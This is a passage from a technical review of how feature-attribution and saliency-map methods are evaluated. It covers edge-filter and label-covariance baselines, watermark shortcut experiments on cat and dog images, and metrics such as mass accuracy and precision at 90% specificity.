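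Under this test, the gradient, Integrated Gradients and Guided Backprop (a gradient that drops negative values during the backward pass) did worse than random rankings on all three image collections, at every level of removal. They were also no better than the Sobel filter. Two other methods did far better than both controls. Both combine the maps of 15 noisy copies of the picture, one by averaging the squared maps and the other by taking the variance of the maps.

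The result shows that the highlighted pixels are not where the pictures concentrate their information about the label. It does not establish whether the original network relied on those pixels, so the gradient may still be informative about that network. As Hooker and colleagues acknowledge, the retrained network is not the one that produced the map, and it can use redundant pixels that the original network did not use.

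### Edge filters as explanations

The Sobel filter estimates how steeply the brightness changes at each pixel, horizontally and vertically, and combines the two. The Laplace filter adds up a pixel's four neighbours and subtracts four times the pixel itself. If a dark area of value 0.2 meets a bright area of value 0.8 along a straight border, the Laplace filter returns 0.6 for the pixels next to the border on the dark side, −0.6 for those on the bright side, and zero elsewhere. Taking absolute values gives a map with a bright line along the border.

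The output of an edge detector can look like a convincing explanation. *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues, 2018) compared this output with maps from established methods and found a striking resemblance, strongest for Guided Backprop. A person who sees a bird's outline highlighted readily believes that the network recognised the bird by its outline. Yet some of the established methods' maps hardly changed when the researchers replaced the network's weights with random ones.

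Adebayo and colleagues give two reasons for the resemblance. The first is that several methods approximately multiply the gradient by the input. Where the input is zero, as in the black background of a handwritten digit, the product is zero whatever the gradient is, so the digit stays visible even if random numbers replace the gradient.

The other reason is the architecture. A convolutional network slides a small filter across the picture and passes each result through a rectifier. If the network has a single layer and adds up its outputs, the gradient at a pixel is the sum of the filter weights from all positions where the result was positive. In a uniform area, the result has the same sign everywhere, so all pixels get the same gradient. Near an edge, the result is positive at some positions and not at others, so the gradient changes. This also happens with random filter weights.

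If the ground truth consists of conspicuous objects, an edge filter can locate it without any knowledge of the task. Oliveira and colleagues pasted artificial white lesions into brain scans and trained networks to tell round lesions from irregular ones. An edge filter cannot tell these shapes apart, but it can find lesions that stand out from the tissue, and the score against the ground truth depends only on finding them. The study included the Laplace and Sobel filters as null baselines. In *XAI-TRIS*, Clark, Wilming and Haufe (2023) found tasks in which the Laplace filter beat nearly all of the explanation methods.

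### Watermarks on cats and dogs

If an image filter scores well, salience could explain a method's success. Testing whether it does requires changing what the network learns while keeping the test picture the same. Clark, Oliveira and colleagues (2026) did this in *Feature salience* with 4,800 pictures of cats and 4,800 of dogs.

They made three versions of the data. In the confounded version, 80% of the dogs and 20% of the cats carry a translucent watermark, so a classifier that uses only the watermark is right 80% of the time. In the balanced version, half of each class carries the watermark, so it doesn't help predict the class. The last version has no watermarks. For each version, they trained convolutional networks on five random splits of the data, with five random initializations per split.

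A companion experiment followed the same plan with 15,000 pictures of animals and 15,000 of vehicles, but changed the lightness of the whole picture. In the confounded version, it darkened half of the animal pictures and brightened half of the vehicle pictures. In the balanced version, it darkened a quarter of each class and brightened another quarter.

The table below gives classification performance as AUROC times 100. AUROC is the probability that the model ranks a random picture of one class above a random picture of the other, so 50 corresponds to guessing.

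| Training data | Confounded test data | Balanced test data | Unmanipulated test data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Watermark, confounded | 92.3 | 79.0 | 86.3 |
| Watermark, balanced | 88.7 | 88.6 | 89.2 |
| No watermark | 84.7 | 87.1 | 89.8 |
| Lightness, confounded | 96.8 | 64.3 | 87.0 |
| Lightness, balanced | 89.2 | 89.1 | 89.6 |
| Normal lightness | 87.5 | 87.7 | 89.8 |

The networks trained on confounded data clearly learned the shortcut. Their performance falls from 92.3 to 79.0 when the watermark stops being informative, and from 96.8 to 64.3 when lightness does. The networks trained on balanced data lose almost no performance on any test set. An explanation that reveals what a network has learned should therefore differ between the two groups.

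Clark and colleagues then took each unmarked test picture, made a copy with the watermark, and applied five attribution methods to both. Besides Integrated Gradients they used Gradient SHAP (a version of SHAP that averages gradients), Deconvolution (which projects the output back to the input and discards negative signals on the way), and two variants of Layer-wise Relevance Propagation, or LRP, which distributes the output score backwards layer by layer. They summarised each map by the relative importance of the watermark:

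$$\mathrm{RIW} = \frac{\text{average importance of a pixel in the watermark}}{\text{average importance of a pixel in the whole picture}}.$$

Without a watermark, the same area had an average RIW between 1.0 and 1.2. The next table shows the averages with the watermark present and the share of the variation in RIW ($R^2$) that each factor explains.

| Map | RIW, confounded training | RIW, balanced training | RIW, no watermark in training | Explained by watermark in test picture | Explained by training, confounded against balanced | Explained by training, all three versions |
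|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deconvolution | 1.4 | 1.3 | 1.8 | 45% | 2% | 31% |
| Integrated Gradients | 1.8 | 1.7 | 2.4 | 64% | 2% | 11% |
| Gradient SHAP | 1.8 | 1.7 | 2.3 | 63% | 2% | 10% |
| LRP-ε | 1.9 | 1.7 | 2.2 | 67% | 3% | 8% |
| LRP-αβ | 2.0 | 1.7 | 3.0 | 54% | 3% | 15% |
| Laplace filter | 1.7 | 1.7 | 1.7 | 39% | 0% | 0% |
| The picture itself | 1.4 | 1.4 | 1.4 | 51% | 0% | 0% |

Whether the watermark is present in the test picture explains 45% to 67% of the variation, while whether it was a shortcut or irrelevant during training explains at most 3%. The Laplace filter gives the watermark about as much importance as most methods do for the balanced networks. The results were similar with watermarks in random positions.

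A user who sees the watermark highlighted therefore cannot infer that the network uses it as a shortcut. That inference made LRP famous after a 2019 study by Lapuschkin and colleagues, in which LRP highlighted a photographer's watermark on pictures of horses. The watermark in that study was related to the class, but the maps from the cat and dog networks suggest that LRP would have highlighted it even if it had not been.

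The broader claim, that what a network has learned plays a negligible role, needs more caution. The 3% covers only the comparison of confounded with balanced training. Across all three versions, training explains 8% to 31% of the variation. These percentages also pool marked and unmarked pictures, so the watermark's presence explains much of the variation and leaves less for training to explain. For Deconvolution, presence explains 45% and training 31%, which is more than half of the remaining 55%.

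The watermark gets the highest importance in networks trained without watermarks. This may be accurate, since their performance drops from 89.8 to 84.7 on the confounded test pictures, so the unfamiliar watermark changes their outputs. A network trained on balanced data may also use the watermark's pixels to subtract it from the animal underneath, as with any suppressor variable. The measure uses absolute values, so it cannot show whether the watermark consistently pushes the output towards "dog", which is probably where a shortcut differs most from a nuisance.

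### Brightness, contrast and the reference input

To separate the effect of brightness from that of edges, Clark and colleagues repeated the watermark experiment with inverted colour values, so that 1 stood for black and 0 for white. The pictures looked the same, the networks performed as well as before, and the absolute values of the Laplace filter did not change. But Gradient SHAP and LRP-ε now gave the watermark less importance than the same area without it, as did Integrated Gradients for networks trained with watermarks. Deconvolution and LRP-αβ still gave it more. The methods that gave the watermark less importance thus behaved like the raw pixel values, and the other two more like an edge filter.

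The choice of reference input explains at least part of this. Suppose a linear model gives a weight of 0.5 to a bright pixel with value 0.9. With zero as the reference input, the pixel contributes 0.45. Inverting the image changes the pixel's value to 0.1, and a model that makes the same predictions has a weight of −0.5, so the contribution becomes −0.05. It is smaller in size because zero now means white instead of black, and a bright watermark differs little from white. The method uses the correct weight in both cases, but its result depends on a convention for storing colours that no user would think of as part of the explanation.

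The lightness experiment fits this account. It measured the importance of the lightness channel relative to the average importance of the three colour channels (hue, lightness and saturation). Four of the five methods gave lightness more importance in brightened pictures and less in darkened ones, regardless of how the network had been trained. The average lightness is 1/3 in the darkened pictures and 2/3 in the brightened ones, so in a linear model with a reference input of zero, the average contribution of a lightness value is twice as large in the brightened pictures, whatever its weight.

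Deconvolution was the exception. For networks with balanced or normal training, it showed no difference between dark, normal and bright pictures. For networks with confounded training, it gave lightness more importance in both dark and bright pictures, the ones whose lightness is informative. So deconvolution can respond to what a network learned about lightness, even though it hardly separated shortcut from nuisance in the watermark experiment.

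Brain scans provide another counterexample. Siegel, Cole and colleagues (2025), in *Explainable AI Methods for Neuroimaging*, trained networks on about 45,000 scans to predict measurements such as the volume of a single brain structure. They corrected the measurements, leaving the scans unchanged, until only that structure was informative. When they removed it from the scans, the networks could predict almost nothing. SmoothGrad, which averages the gradients of many noisy copies of the input, located the structures reliably, including ones with little contrast. LRP highlighted large areas outside the target and did disproportionately well on the fluid-filled ventricles, which are large and stand out. On photographs, however, LRP did better than SmoothGrad.

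Salience therefore influences some methods much more than others, and a benchmark with conspicuous targets favours the more strongly influenced ones. Including an edge filter among the baselines at least shows how much of a method's score could come from salience. Making the targets blend into their surroundings, as Clark and colleagues recommend, would go further.

### What a covariance baseline would have added

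The watermark and lightness experiments don't include a label covariance map as a baseline. They can therefore show that attribution maps resemble maps computed from the test picture, but not whether the attribution maps identify informative features better than a map computed from the training data alone. The experiments also measure importance only where the researchers intervened, because nobody knows which pixels in a picture of a cat are informative.

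By a rough estimate, a covariance map would easily separate the confounded and balanced versions of the data when the watermark is in its fixed position, whereas the five attribution methods barely did. The watermark lightens a mid-grey pixel from 0.5 to about 0.85. In the confounded data, the share of pictures with the watermark is 60 percentage points higher for dogs than for cats, so the class averages of that pixel differ by about 0.6 × 0.35 = 0.21. The covariance is half of this, about 0.1. With 6,720 training pictures and a standard deviation of 0.3 per pixel, the random error is about 0.004. In the balanced data, the watermark adds nothing to the covariance.

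The covariance map would also be the same if the network had been trained to ignore the watermark. The evidence that the networks used the shortcut is the fall from 92.3 to 79.0 in the AUROC table. The covariance map can show that a shortcut is available, which is useful before training, but one has to test the network to learn whether it used the shortcut.

### The two roles of the label covariance map

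The label covariance map is a null baseline for the claim that a method must use the model because its map agrees well with the ground truth. Any score the covariance map reaches can be achieved without a model, so if the method scores the same or lower, its score does not show that it uses the model. This holds for every kind of data and needs no assumption about how features relate to the label.

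A higher score than the covariance map doesn't prove that a method uses the model, because the covariance map also ignores the individual input. The method could score higher by combining general patterns in the data with the visible contents of one image. Multiplying the covariance map by the input would give a closer baseline that lacks only the model.

The covariance map can also serve as a reference for how well the informative features can be recovered, but its value in this role depends on the data. Wilming and colleagues describe the map as optimal when features and label have a linear relationship, which is mostly true of their gendered sentences. On such data, the gap between a method's score and the map's score measures how much information about the features the method loses. The map is useless as a reference when no feature is individually related to the label.

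Even on linear data, a method can beat the covariance map on mass accuracy just by producing a more concentrated map. Suppose there are 100 features with a standard deviation of 1, and only four of them covary with a label coded −1 and +1, each with a covariance of 0.1. With 10,000 examples, each estimated covariance has a random error of about 0.01. The absolute values of the estimates add up to about 0.4 for the four informative features and about 0.77 for the other 96, so the mass accuracy is only 0.34. Squaring every estimate raises it to about 0.81 without adding any information.

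Mixing up the roles can lead to two mistakes. Suppose random noise scores 0.20 on a linear benchmark, a method 0.55 and the covariance map 0.70. Someone who takes the covariance map for the best explanation would give an auditor the same map for every model trained on those data, including a model that ignores half of the informative features. Someone who treats 0.70 as the minimum for a sound method would reject a method that correctly describes a model relying on a suppressor variable. As a null baseline, the covariance map's 0.70 shows only that the method's 0.55 is not evidence that its explanations depend on the model. As a reference, it shows that the method recovers less than the data allow.

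Language researchers have faced the same problem with *partial-input baselines*. In a task where a model decides whether one sentence follows from another, such a baseline gets only one of the two. If it does well, that sentence contains a cue to the answer, but this shows "that a cue exists, not that models use it", as *Auditing Failure Attribution* (2026) puts it. A low score can also be misread. *Misleading Failures of Partial-input Baselines* (2019) describes a dataset with one code word hidden in each sentence, where the label can be determined only from both words together. A model given either sentence alone scores at chance, while a model given both can score perfectly without understanding the sentences. Similarly, a covariance map that scores at chance does not prove that success on a benchmark requires the trained model, because an edge filter might still do well.

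Using separate low and high baselines avoids much of the confusion. *Assessing the (Un)Trustworthiness of Saliency Maps for Localizing Abnormalities in Medical Imaging* (Arun, Gaw and colleagues, 2020) used both for chest X-rays. The low baseline was a single map, the same for every patient, made by averaging all the expert outlines of the disease in the training and validation images. The high baseline was a network trained specifically to find the disease. For a collapsed lung, the fixed map scored 0.142 and the network scored 0.404 on a measure of localisation where 1 is perfect. Eight attribution methods scored between 0.024 and 0.224.

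Only XRAI, which scores whole regions of a picture instead of single pixels, was significantly better than the fixed map. Three methods tied with the fixed map and four were worse. Arun and colleagues also randomised the network's weights and checked whether the methods' maps changed enough. The three methods tied with the fixed map passed this check, but XRAI failed it despite having the best localisation score.

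## Why a ground truth taken from the data rewards a map that ignores the model

XRAI could locate disease best and still fail the randomisation check because the localisation score compares a map only with the experts' outlines. Benchmarks that derive their ground truth from the data also score a map without reference to the model. If the relationship between features and label is linear, one can prove that a map computed without any model must score well.

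### The statistical association property

When a map highlights a brain region as important for predicting a disease, readers usually take the region to be related to the disease, and perhaps to cause it. In *Scrutinizing XAI*, Wilming and colleagues turned this assumption into a requirement. They argued that a feature should count as important only if it is statistically dependent on the label, and they defined the set of features that qualify:

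$$\mathcal{F}^+ = \{\, j : X_j \not\perp Y \,\}.$$

The crossed-out symbol $\perp$ stands for "not independent". In the two-channel example, $\mathcal{F}^+$ contains $x_1$ but not the suppressor $x_2$.

*GECOBench* gives the requirement a name. According to Wilming and colleagues, an attribution method has the *statistical association property* if every feature to which it gives non-zero importance (in practice, importance significantly above zero) is statistically dependent on the label:

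$$\text{importance of feature } j \neq 0 \;\Rightarrow\; X_j \not\perp Y.$$

The property forbids importance outside $\mathcal{F}^+$ but does not require any inside it. A map of zeros satisfies it, and so does a map that marks one informative word and misses ten others. The property is therefore a necessary condition for importance, not a full definition. Wilming and colleagues acknowledge this by calling the members of $\mathcal{F}^+$ "potentially" important and describing the set as everything that any combination of model and method could reasonably highlight.

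For linear models, Wilming and colleagues define a second set containing the features that a particular model uses, which are those with non-zero weights. In the two-channel example, this set contains both $x_1$ and $x_2$. They suggest that practitioners could take the overlap of the two sets, which here contains only $x_1$ because $x_2$ is used but not informative.

Building $\mathcal{F}^+$ for a benchmark takes care, because the absence of something can also be informative. In the simplest task of *XAI-TRIS*, images of one class contain a T-shaped figure near the top left, and images of the other class contain an L-shaped figure near the bottom right. A model can recognise the second class from the empty space at the top left. Clark and colleagues therefore count both positions as correct in every image. If the ground truth included only the visible figure, a map that correctly marked the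 empty space would lose points.

With enough examples, the label covariance map has the statistical association property on any data, linear or not, because independence implies zero covariance.

### The argument step by step

Three premises lead from this definition to the high scores of the label covariance map.

1. $\mathcal{F}^+$ depends only on the joint distribution of features and label.
2. The metric compares an explanation map with $\mathcal{F}^+$ and uses no other information.
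3. On linear data, the covariance with the label is non-zero for every feature in $\mathcal{F}^+$ and zero for all others.

With enough examples, the label covariance map therefore ranks all of $\mathcal{F}^+$ above everything else. Its score is then close to the maximum for every model the benchmark might use, including an untrained one.

$\mathcal{F}^+$ is defined from the data alone, so retraining, replacing or damaging the model does not change it. The textbook *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023) objects to localisation scores on these grounds, arguing that the true explanation of a prediction depends on the input and the model, whereas a comparison with marked locations takes only the input and the label into account.

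Some benchmarks define their ground truth in other ways that also ignore the model. In *Ground Truth Evaluation of Neural Network Explanations with CLEVR-XAI*, Arras, Osman and Samek (2020) trained a network to answer questions such as "What material is the tiny cyan sphere?" about pictures of geometric objects. The ground truth comes from the program that generated the question. There was no single way to decide which objects are relevant to a complex question, so Arras and colleagues built four masks of increasing size, from the objects that the question singles out to all objects in the scene. A map's mass accuracy stays the same or rises as the mask grows, even though the map and the network do not change.

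The second premise holds for all the metrics discussed below. Mass accuracy, for example, is

$$\mathrm{MA} = \frac{\sum_{j \in \mathcal{F}^+} |s_j|}{\sum_{j} |s_j|},$$

where $s_j$ is the importance of feature $j$. The model can influence this number only through the map $s$. If the map does not depend on the model, neither does the score.

The third premise is the only one that restricts the kind of data. For the 8 × 8 images in *Scrutinizing XAI*, it follows from the rule that generates them:

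$$x = \lambda_1 a\,y + \lambda_2 d\,\rho + \lambda_3 \eta.$$

Here $a$ is the signal pattern, $d$ the disturbance pattern, $\rho$ the random strength of the disturbance and $\eta$ the noise, while the numbers $\lambda$ set how strong each part is. The label $y$ is −1 or +1 with equal probability, so its variance is 1, and it is independent of $\rho$ and $\eta$. The last two terms therefore drop out of the covariance:

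$$\mathrm{Cov}(x_j, y) = \lambda_1 a_j.$$

The label covariance map is the signal pattern times a constant, so it is non-zero on the informative pixels and zero everywhere else. Wilming and colleagues therefore write that, in the linear case, analysing the covariance is enough to perform optimally under their metrics.

*GECOBench* shows how little the model affects this score. In the version of its gender task where all gendered words change, the language model BERT classified 65.2% of the test sentences correctly with no training on the task, and 99.7% after Wilming and colleagues fine-tuned most of the network. The label covariance map gets the same score for both models. A high score is therefore no evidence that a map describes the model, although the map may still do so.

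The statistical association property was only a necessary condition, but satisfying it is enough for a perfect score, because mass accuracy is 1 exactly when a map places no importance outside $\mathcal{F}^+$.

### How the metrics treat omissions

A model may use only some of the informative features. A map that describes such a model correctly will leave out the others, and whether this lowers its score depends on the metric.

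| Metric | How it works | Effect of leaving out an informative feature |
|---|---|---|
| Top-$k$ precision | Takes the $k$ features with the most importance, where $k$ is the size of $\mathcal{F}^+$, and reports the share that lies in $\mathcal{F}^+$ | Costs $1/k$ if an uninformative feature takes its place |
| AUROC | Probability that a random feature from $\mathcal{F}^+$ has more importance than a random feature from outside, with ties counting half | Lowers the score, because the feature no longer outranks the uninformative ones |
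| Precision at 90% specificity | Sets the lowest threshold that keeps out at least 90% of the uninformative features, and reports the share of $\mathcal{F}^+$ among the features above it | None if the rest of the map is exactly zero, otherwise some loss |
| Mass accuracy | Share of total importance that falls on $\mathcal{F}^+$ | None |
| Earth mover's score | 1 minus the cheapest cost of moving the map's importance until it covers $\mathcal{F}^+$ evenly, divided by the largest distance between two pixels | Lowers the score, more so if the omitted pixel is far from the highlighted ones |

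Arras and colleagues introduced mass accuracy and top-$k$ precision (which they call relevance rank accuracy) to avoid a weakness of the usual overlap measures for locating objects. Those measures penalise a map that covers only part of an object, although a classifier might recognise the object from that part. Mass accuracy removes this penalty, but top-$k$ precision still has it because $k$ counts every pixel of the object, whether the classifier uses it or not.

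In *Scrutinizing XAI*, Wilming and colleagues chose precision at 90% specificity for the same reason. They write that informative features with low scores do not affect it. This is strictly true only if the low scores are zero. Suppose an image has 24 informative pixels and 40 others, so up to four of the others can score above the threshold. A map that scores all 24 informative pixels above the rest has a precision of 24/28, or 0.86. If a map highlights only four informative pixels and gives small random values to all remaining pixels, four uninformative pixels and, by chance, about two more informative ones score above the threshold, so its precision is about 6/10, or 0.6.

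Clark and colleagues show that a map of part of a figure gets a better earth mover's score than a map of the figure's outline. They acknowledge that omissions affect both this score and top-$k$ precision to some degree, and they added mass accuracy for that reason.

### A sentence of ten words

In practice, the number of examples determines how close the label covariance map comes to the maximum. In an invented example, a sentence has ten words, two of them informative, and its label is −1 or +1. Each informative word has a covariance of 0.3 with the label. Each of the other eight has a variance of 1 and a true covariance of zero with the label. There are 3,864 training sentences, as many as *GECOBench* uses.

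The estimated covariance of an uninformative word has a random error with a standard deviation of $1/\sqrt{3864}$, or 0.016. The average absolute value of a normally distributed error is about 0.8 times its standard deviation, which gives 0.013 for each uninformative word. The expected mass accuracy is roughly

$$\frac{2 \times 0.3}{2 \times 0.3 + 8 \times 0.013} \approx 0.85.$$

A map of random numbers would score 2/10 on average. The label covariance map's top-$k$ precision and AUROC are both nearly 1, because 0.3 is almost 19 times the random error, so no uninformative word is likely to come near it.

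With only 100 training sentences, the mass accuracy would fall to about 0.48. With all 3,864 training sentences, but a 40-word sentence to explain that has two informative words, it would be about 0.55, compared with 0.05 for random numbers. Scores from long and short sentences are therefore not directly comparable.

### Four pixels with the same content

A second invented example shows what happens when the model uses only part of $\mathcal{F}^+$. The label is the signal $s$, which is −1 or +1 with equal probability, and a disturbance $d$ has a standard deviation of 0.5. Eight pixels lie in a row. The first four each equal $s + d$, the fifth equals $2d$, and the last three contain unrelated noise. The informative pixels are the first four.

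One model reads only pixel 1 and is right about 98% of the time. Another subtracts half of pixel 5 from pixel 1, which leaves exactly $s$, so it is always right. The table lists scores for the absolute values of both models' exact weights, the label covariance map for unlimited data, and a map that gives every pixel the same importance. Where pixels tie for a place in the top four, the table gives the average score over random tie-breaks.

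| Map | Top-4 precision | AUROC | Precision at 90% specificity | Mass accuracy | Earth mover's score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weights of the model that reads pixel 1 | 0.57 | 0.63 | 1 | 1 | 0.79 |
| Weights of the model that reads pixels 1 and 5 | 0.50 | 0.53 | 1 | 0.67 | 0.86 |
| Label covariance map | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Equal importance everywhere | 0.50 | 0.50 | undefined | 0.50 | 0.71 |

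The weights fully and exactly describe the model that reads only pixel 1. They get full mass accuracy but lose almost half of the top-4 precision, because the three identical pixels that the model ignores are tied with the noise pixels. The label covariance map scores perfectly on both metrics, but it is wrong about this model at three of the eight pixels, since changing pixels 2, 3 or 4 would not affect the output.

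The earth mover's score gives odd results here. If the model read pixel 2 instead of pixel 1, its exact weights would score 0.86 instead of 0.79, although the two pixels have the same content. The model that also uses pixel 5 scores higher than the one that does not, because pixel 5 happens to be next to the informative block. Giving every pixel the same importance, regardless of the model, scores only 0.08 lower than the first model's exact weights.

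A metric that tolerates omissions thus makes the benchmark fairer to methods that describe a selective model, but the label covariance map still gets a perfect score on all five metrics.

### What a low score can mean

If a map scores poorly because it places importance outside $\mathcal{F}^+$, the model may really use those features, or the attribution method may be misreporting the model. For example, a language model biased by its earlier training might use the word "kitchen" to classify a sentence as female. A map that gives "kitchen" 30% of the importance cannot have a mass accuracy above 0.7, even if it describes the model correctly. If the model ignored the word, the same map would be wrong.

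The choice of metric can rule out some harmless reasons for a low score. In *Scrutinizing XAI*, permutation importance (which shuffles a feature's values and measures the loss in accuracy) and Anchors (which looks for a small set of features that fixes the prediction) produced maps with few highlighted pixels. They trailed the other methods by less on precision at 90% specificity than on AUROC, as expected if missing relevant pixels was part of the problem. But the ranking of the methods stayed similar, so Wilming and colleagues conclude that sparse maps only partly explain the poor results.

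To find out whether a low score is due to the model or the method, researchers have to vary what the model learns, as Clark and colleagues did in the watermark experiment on cats and dogs. They predicted that if networks used the watermark as a suppressor, the maps would give it more importance for networks trained with it on half of each class than for networks that had never seen it. Instead, the maps gave it more importance for the networks that had never seen it. Whether the watermark was a shortcut also made little difference to the maps, so at least part of a low score on such images is probably due to the method.

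### Does high accuracy tie the ground truth to the model?

Benchmark designers choose which models they run attribution methods on. In *XAI-TRIS*, Clark and colleagues adjusted the strength of the signal until the models reached an average test accuracy of at least 80%, and they scored maps only for images that every suitable model classified correctly. One could object that a model that solves the task must have found the informative features, so $\mathcal{F}^+$ does describe the model.

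In the linear images, a model that does better than chance must use at least one pixel inside $\mathcal{F}^+$, but it need not use more than one. The pixels outside $\mathcal{F}^+$ contain only disturbance and noise, which carry no information about the label, even in combination. In the row of eight pixels, a model that reads pixel 1 and a model that reads pixel 2 give the same output for every image, so no accuracy requirement can distinguish them.

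*AttributionLab* (2023) contains the same warning about synthetic ground truths as *XAI-Units*. *The Blame Problem in Evaluating Local Explanations, and How to Tackle it* (2023) shows a small neural network whose decision surface does not match the importance scores that come with its synthetic training data.

The results of *XAI-TRIS* also support this. In one task, the figures appear in random positions and orientations on a smooth, blotchy background. A fully connected network classified 99.5% of the test images correctly and a convolutional network classified all of them correctly, but the maps for the convolutional network scored much higher. Maps for both networks were scored against the same $\mathcal{F}^+$. The networks may have used different pixels, or the attribution methods may have worked better on one architecture, and we can't tell which from the scores.

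Zhou, Booth and colleagues (2021), in *Do Feature Attribution Methods Correctly Attribute Features?*, found a way to make a model's accuracy much more informative about which features it uses. They had noticed a problem with an earlier benchmark in which the background perfectly predicted whether a picture showed a dog or a bird. The benchmark's ground truth was the background, but a model could reach high accuracy from the background alone, the animal alone, or both, so its accuracy did not show which it had used.

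To fix this, they make the original content unreliable by keeping each label with probability $r$ and flipping it otherwise, so no model can expect accuracy above $\max(r, 1-r)$ from that content. Then they alter part of each picture according to its new label, for example by adding a watermark to all positive cases. A model whose accuracy exceeds the bound must be using the alteration, since luck is an unlikely explanation. With $r = 0.5$ and 200 test pictures, a model that ignores the alteration has about a 0.3% chance of getting 60% or more right.

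Zhou and colleagues trained 100 networks in this way to distinguish pairs of similar bird species, with labels assigned at random before the pictures were altered. The alterations included watermarks, blurring and changes in brightness. Of these networks, 70% reached a test accuracy above 95%. Zhou and colleagues expected a correct map to place nearly all of its importance on the altered region, and they measured that share with the same formula as mass accuracy. SHAP came closest, with an average of 69% when the altered region covered 40% of the picture. A random map would have scored 40%.

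This design proves that the network relies on the altered region as a whole. It does not show which pixels within the region the network uses, since a few strokes of a watermark may be enough, or that the network uses nothing outside the region. Zhou and colleagues assume that it uses nothing else, because they hold that any reliance on uninformative features harms performance and should disappear as accuracy rises. Suppressor variables contradict this assumption. For instance, comparing a region with its surroundings helps a network detect that the region is unusually bright, so an accurate network has good reason to use the surrounding pixels even though they are independent of the label. Some of the 31% that SHAP placed outside the altered region could therefore be correct.

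How far an accurate model can move outside $\mathcal{F}^+$ follows from a formula in *Theoretical Behavior of XAI Methods in the Presence of Suppressor Variables*. Wilming and colleagues consider two features whose noise has standard deviations $s_1$ and $s_2$ and correlation $c$. Only the first feature contains the label. The weights of the best possible classifier satisfy

$$\frac{w_2}{w_1} = -c\,\frac{s_1}{s_2},$$

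so it uses the suppressor whenever the noise is correlated. For one of their settings, with $c = 0.8$, $s_1^2 = 0.8$ and $s_2^2 = 0.5$, the ratio is about −1.01. This classifier is right about 97% of the time, and a map of its exact weights has a mass accuracy of 0.50, no better than random numbers. A classifier that ignores the suppressor is right about 87% of the time, and its weights get a mass accuracy of 1. An accuracy threshold of 80% would admit both classifiers. Raising it to 90% would exclude the one that stays inside $\mathcal{F}^+$ and keep the one that does not.

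Suppose, though, that a benchmark admitted only models that use all of $\mathcal{F}^+$ and nothing else. $\mathcal{F}^+$ would then describe the model, as the objection requires. But on linear data, the label covariance map would mark the right features for every admissible model, so a method that examined the model would still have no advantage over it. To separate the two, a benchmark needs models that use different features of the same data, and a strict accuracy requirement tends to remove those differences.

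## Benchmarks on linear images and gendered sentences

Three benchmarks have compared covariance-based maps with other maps on data with known answers. Two use simulated data that follow a linear rule, for which theory predicts that covariance-based maps will score close to the maximum. The third uses matched versions of English sentences, and its results depend on how the researchers wrote the versions and turned the words into numbers.

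### Sixty-four simulated channels

Haufe and colleagues extended their two-channel example to 64 channels in an 8 × 8 grid. Each simulated measurement is a mixture of 10% signal, 60% disturbance and 30% noise. The signal appears in the upper left and lower left corners, with opposite signs. The disturbance appears in the upper left and upper right corners, so it is much stronger than the signal in the upper left. They generated 100 datasets of 1,000 measurements each. The noise is correlated between channels, and its covariance matrix differs between datasets.

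The signal's strength is the label (−1 or +1) plus random variation with a standard deviation of 1, so even a classifier that recovered the signal perfectly would be right only about 84% of the time.

They fitted logistic regression to every dataset in three ways: without a penalty, with a penalty on the absolute size of the weights (which sets many of them to zero), and with a penalty on the squared weights. They converted each set of weights into an activation pattern and also estimated a second version of each pattern that favours few channels. With the label covariance map and a map of each channel's correlation with the label, this gave eleven maps. The table shows each map's correlation with the true signal pattern across the 64 channels.

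| Map | Correlation with the true pattern |
|---|---|
| Weights, no penalty | 0.44 |
| Weights, penalty on absolute size | 0.65 |
| Weights, penalty on squares | 0.76 |
| Correlation with the label | 0.87 |
| Label covariance map and all six activation patterns | 0.96 to 0.99 |

The label covariance map is computed without a classifier, yet it does not differ significantly from any of the six activation patterns. The three classifiers have very different weights, but converting the weights into patterns removes nearly all of the differences. For logistic regression, the difference between the pattern and the label covariance map can therefore be too small to matter.

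A penalty can make an activation pattern highlight a suppressor variable, as the ridge regression example showed, but that hardly happened here. This is probably because there were 1,000 measurements for only 64 channels, so a penalty chosen by how well the model predicted held-out data would have been mild. The random variation in the signal limited accuracy to 84%, but it did not distort the pattern because it reaches the channels in the same proportions as the label does.

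Haufe and colleagues also measured stability by taking the variance of each channel's entry over the 100 datasets and averaging it over the channels. The weights were much less stable than the patterns, the covariances and the correlations. This is expected when the noise changes between datasets, because the weights have to cancel that noise. But a stable entry is not necessarily informative. In the upper right corner, which contains no signal, all the classifiers had large, highly stable weights that would have passed a significance test.

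### Logistic regression on small images

In *Scrutinizing XAI*, Wilming and colleagues turned the same layout into images of 8 × 8 pixels and tested many more methods. They set the signal's share of the mixture to 0, 0.02, 0.04, 0.06 or 0.08, and divided the rest equally between disturbance and noise. At each level they generated 100 datasets of 1,000 images, each split into 800 for training and 200 for validation.

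These shares apply to amplitudes, so even at the highest level the signal makes up only about 1.5% of the total variance. Logistic regression still classified the images almost perfectly at that level, because it can use some pixels to cancel the disturbance in others. With no signal, its accuracy was 50% on the validation images and 60% on the training images, where it overfit.

All maps scored at chance when there was no signal. As the signal grew, the activation pattern, FIRM, PatternNet and PatternAttribution consistently had the highest AUROC, approaching a perfect score at the highest signal level. LIME and permutation importance levelled off at about 0.6. SHAP, Layer-wise Relevance Propagation and Deep Taylor Decomposition were in between. For methods that explain single images, these scores are for the average of the absolute maps over the validation images.

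On a linear model, three of the four winning methods are variants of the fourth, the activation pattern. The result is therefore strong evidence for one formula rather than four independent successes.

Several of the other methods gave the upper right corner, which has only disturbance, about as much importance as the upper left. Permutation importance and Layer-wise Relevance Propagation gave the lower left corner, which has signal and no disturbance, much less importance than either upper corner. A classifier needs the upper right corner to remove the disturbance from the upper left, so these maps may describe the classifier reasonably well. A variant of the experiment removed the signal from the lower left corner, which left only 8 informative pixels, all under the disturbance. The classifiers then had to rely more on the upper right corner, and the methods that highlight suppressors lost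 a good deal of precision at 90% specificity. The activation pattern and FIRM remained the best global maps.

None of these maps is strictly a label covariance map. The activation pattern uses the model's output, and so does Wilming and colleagues' formula for the correlation map. In discussing the results, however, they describe the correlation map as the correlation between a pixel and the class label. They attribute the correlation map's more variable scores to the disturbance in the upper left corner. Output and label give similar maps when the classifier is almost perfect, but the maps can differ at low signal levels.

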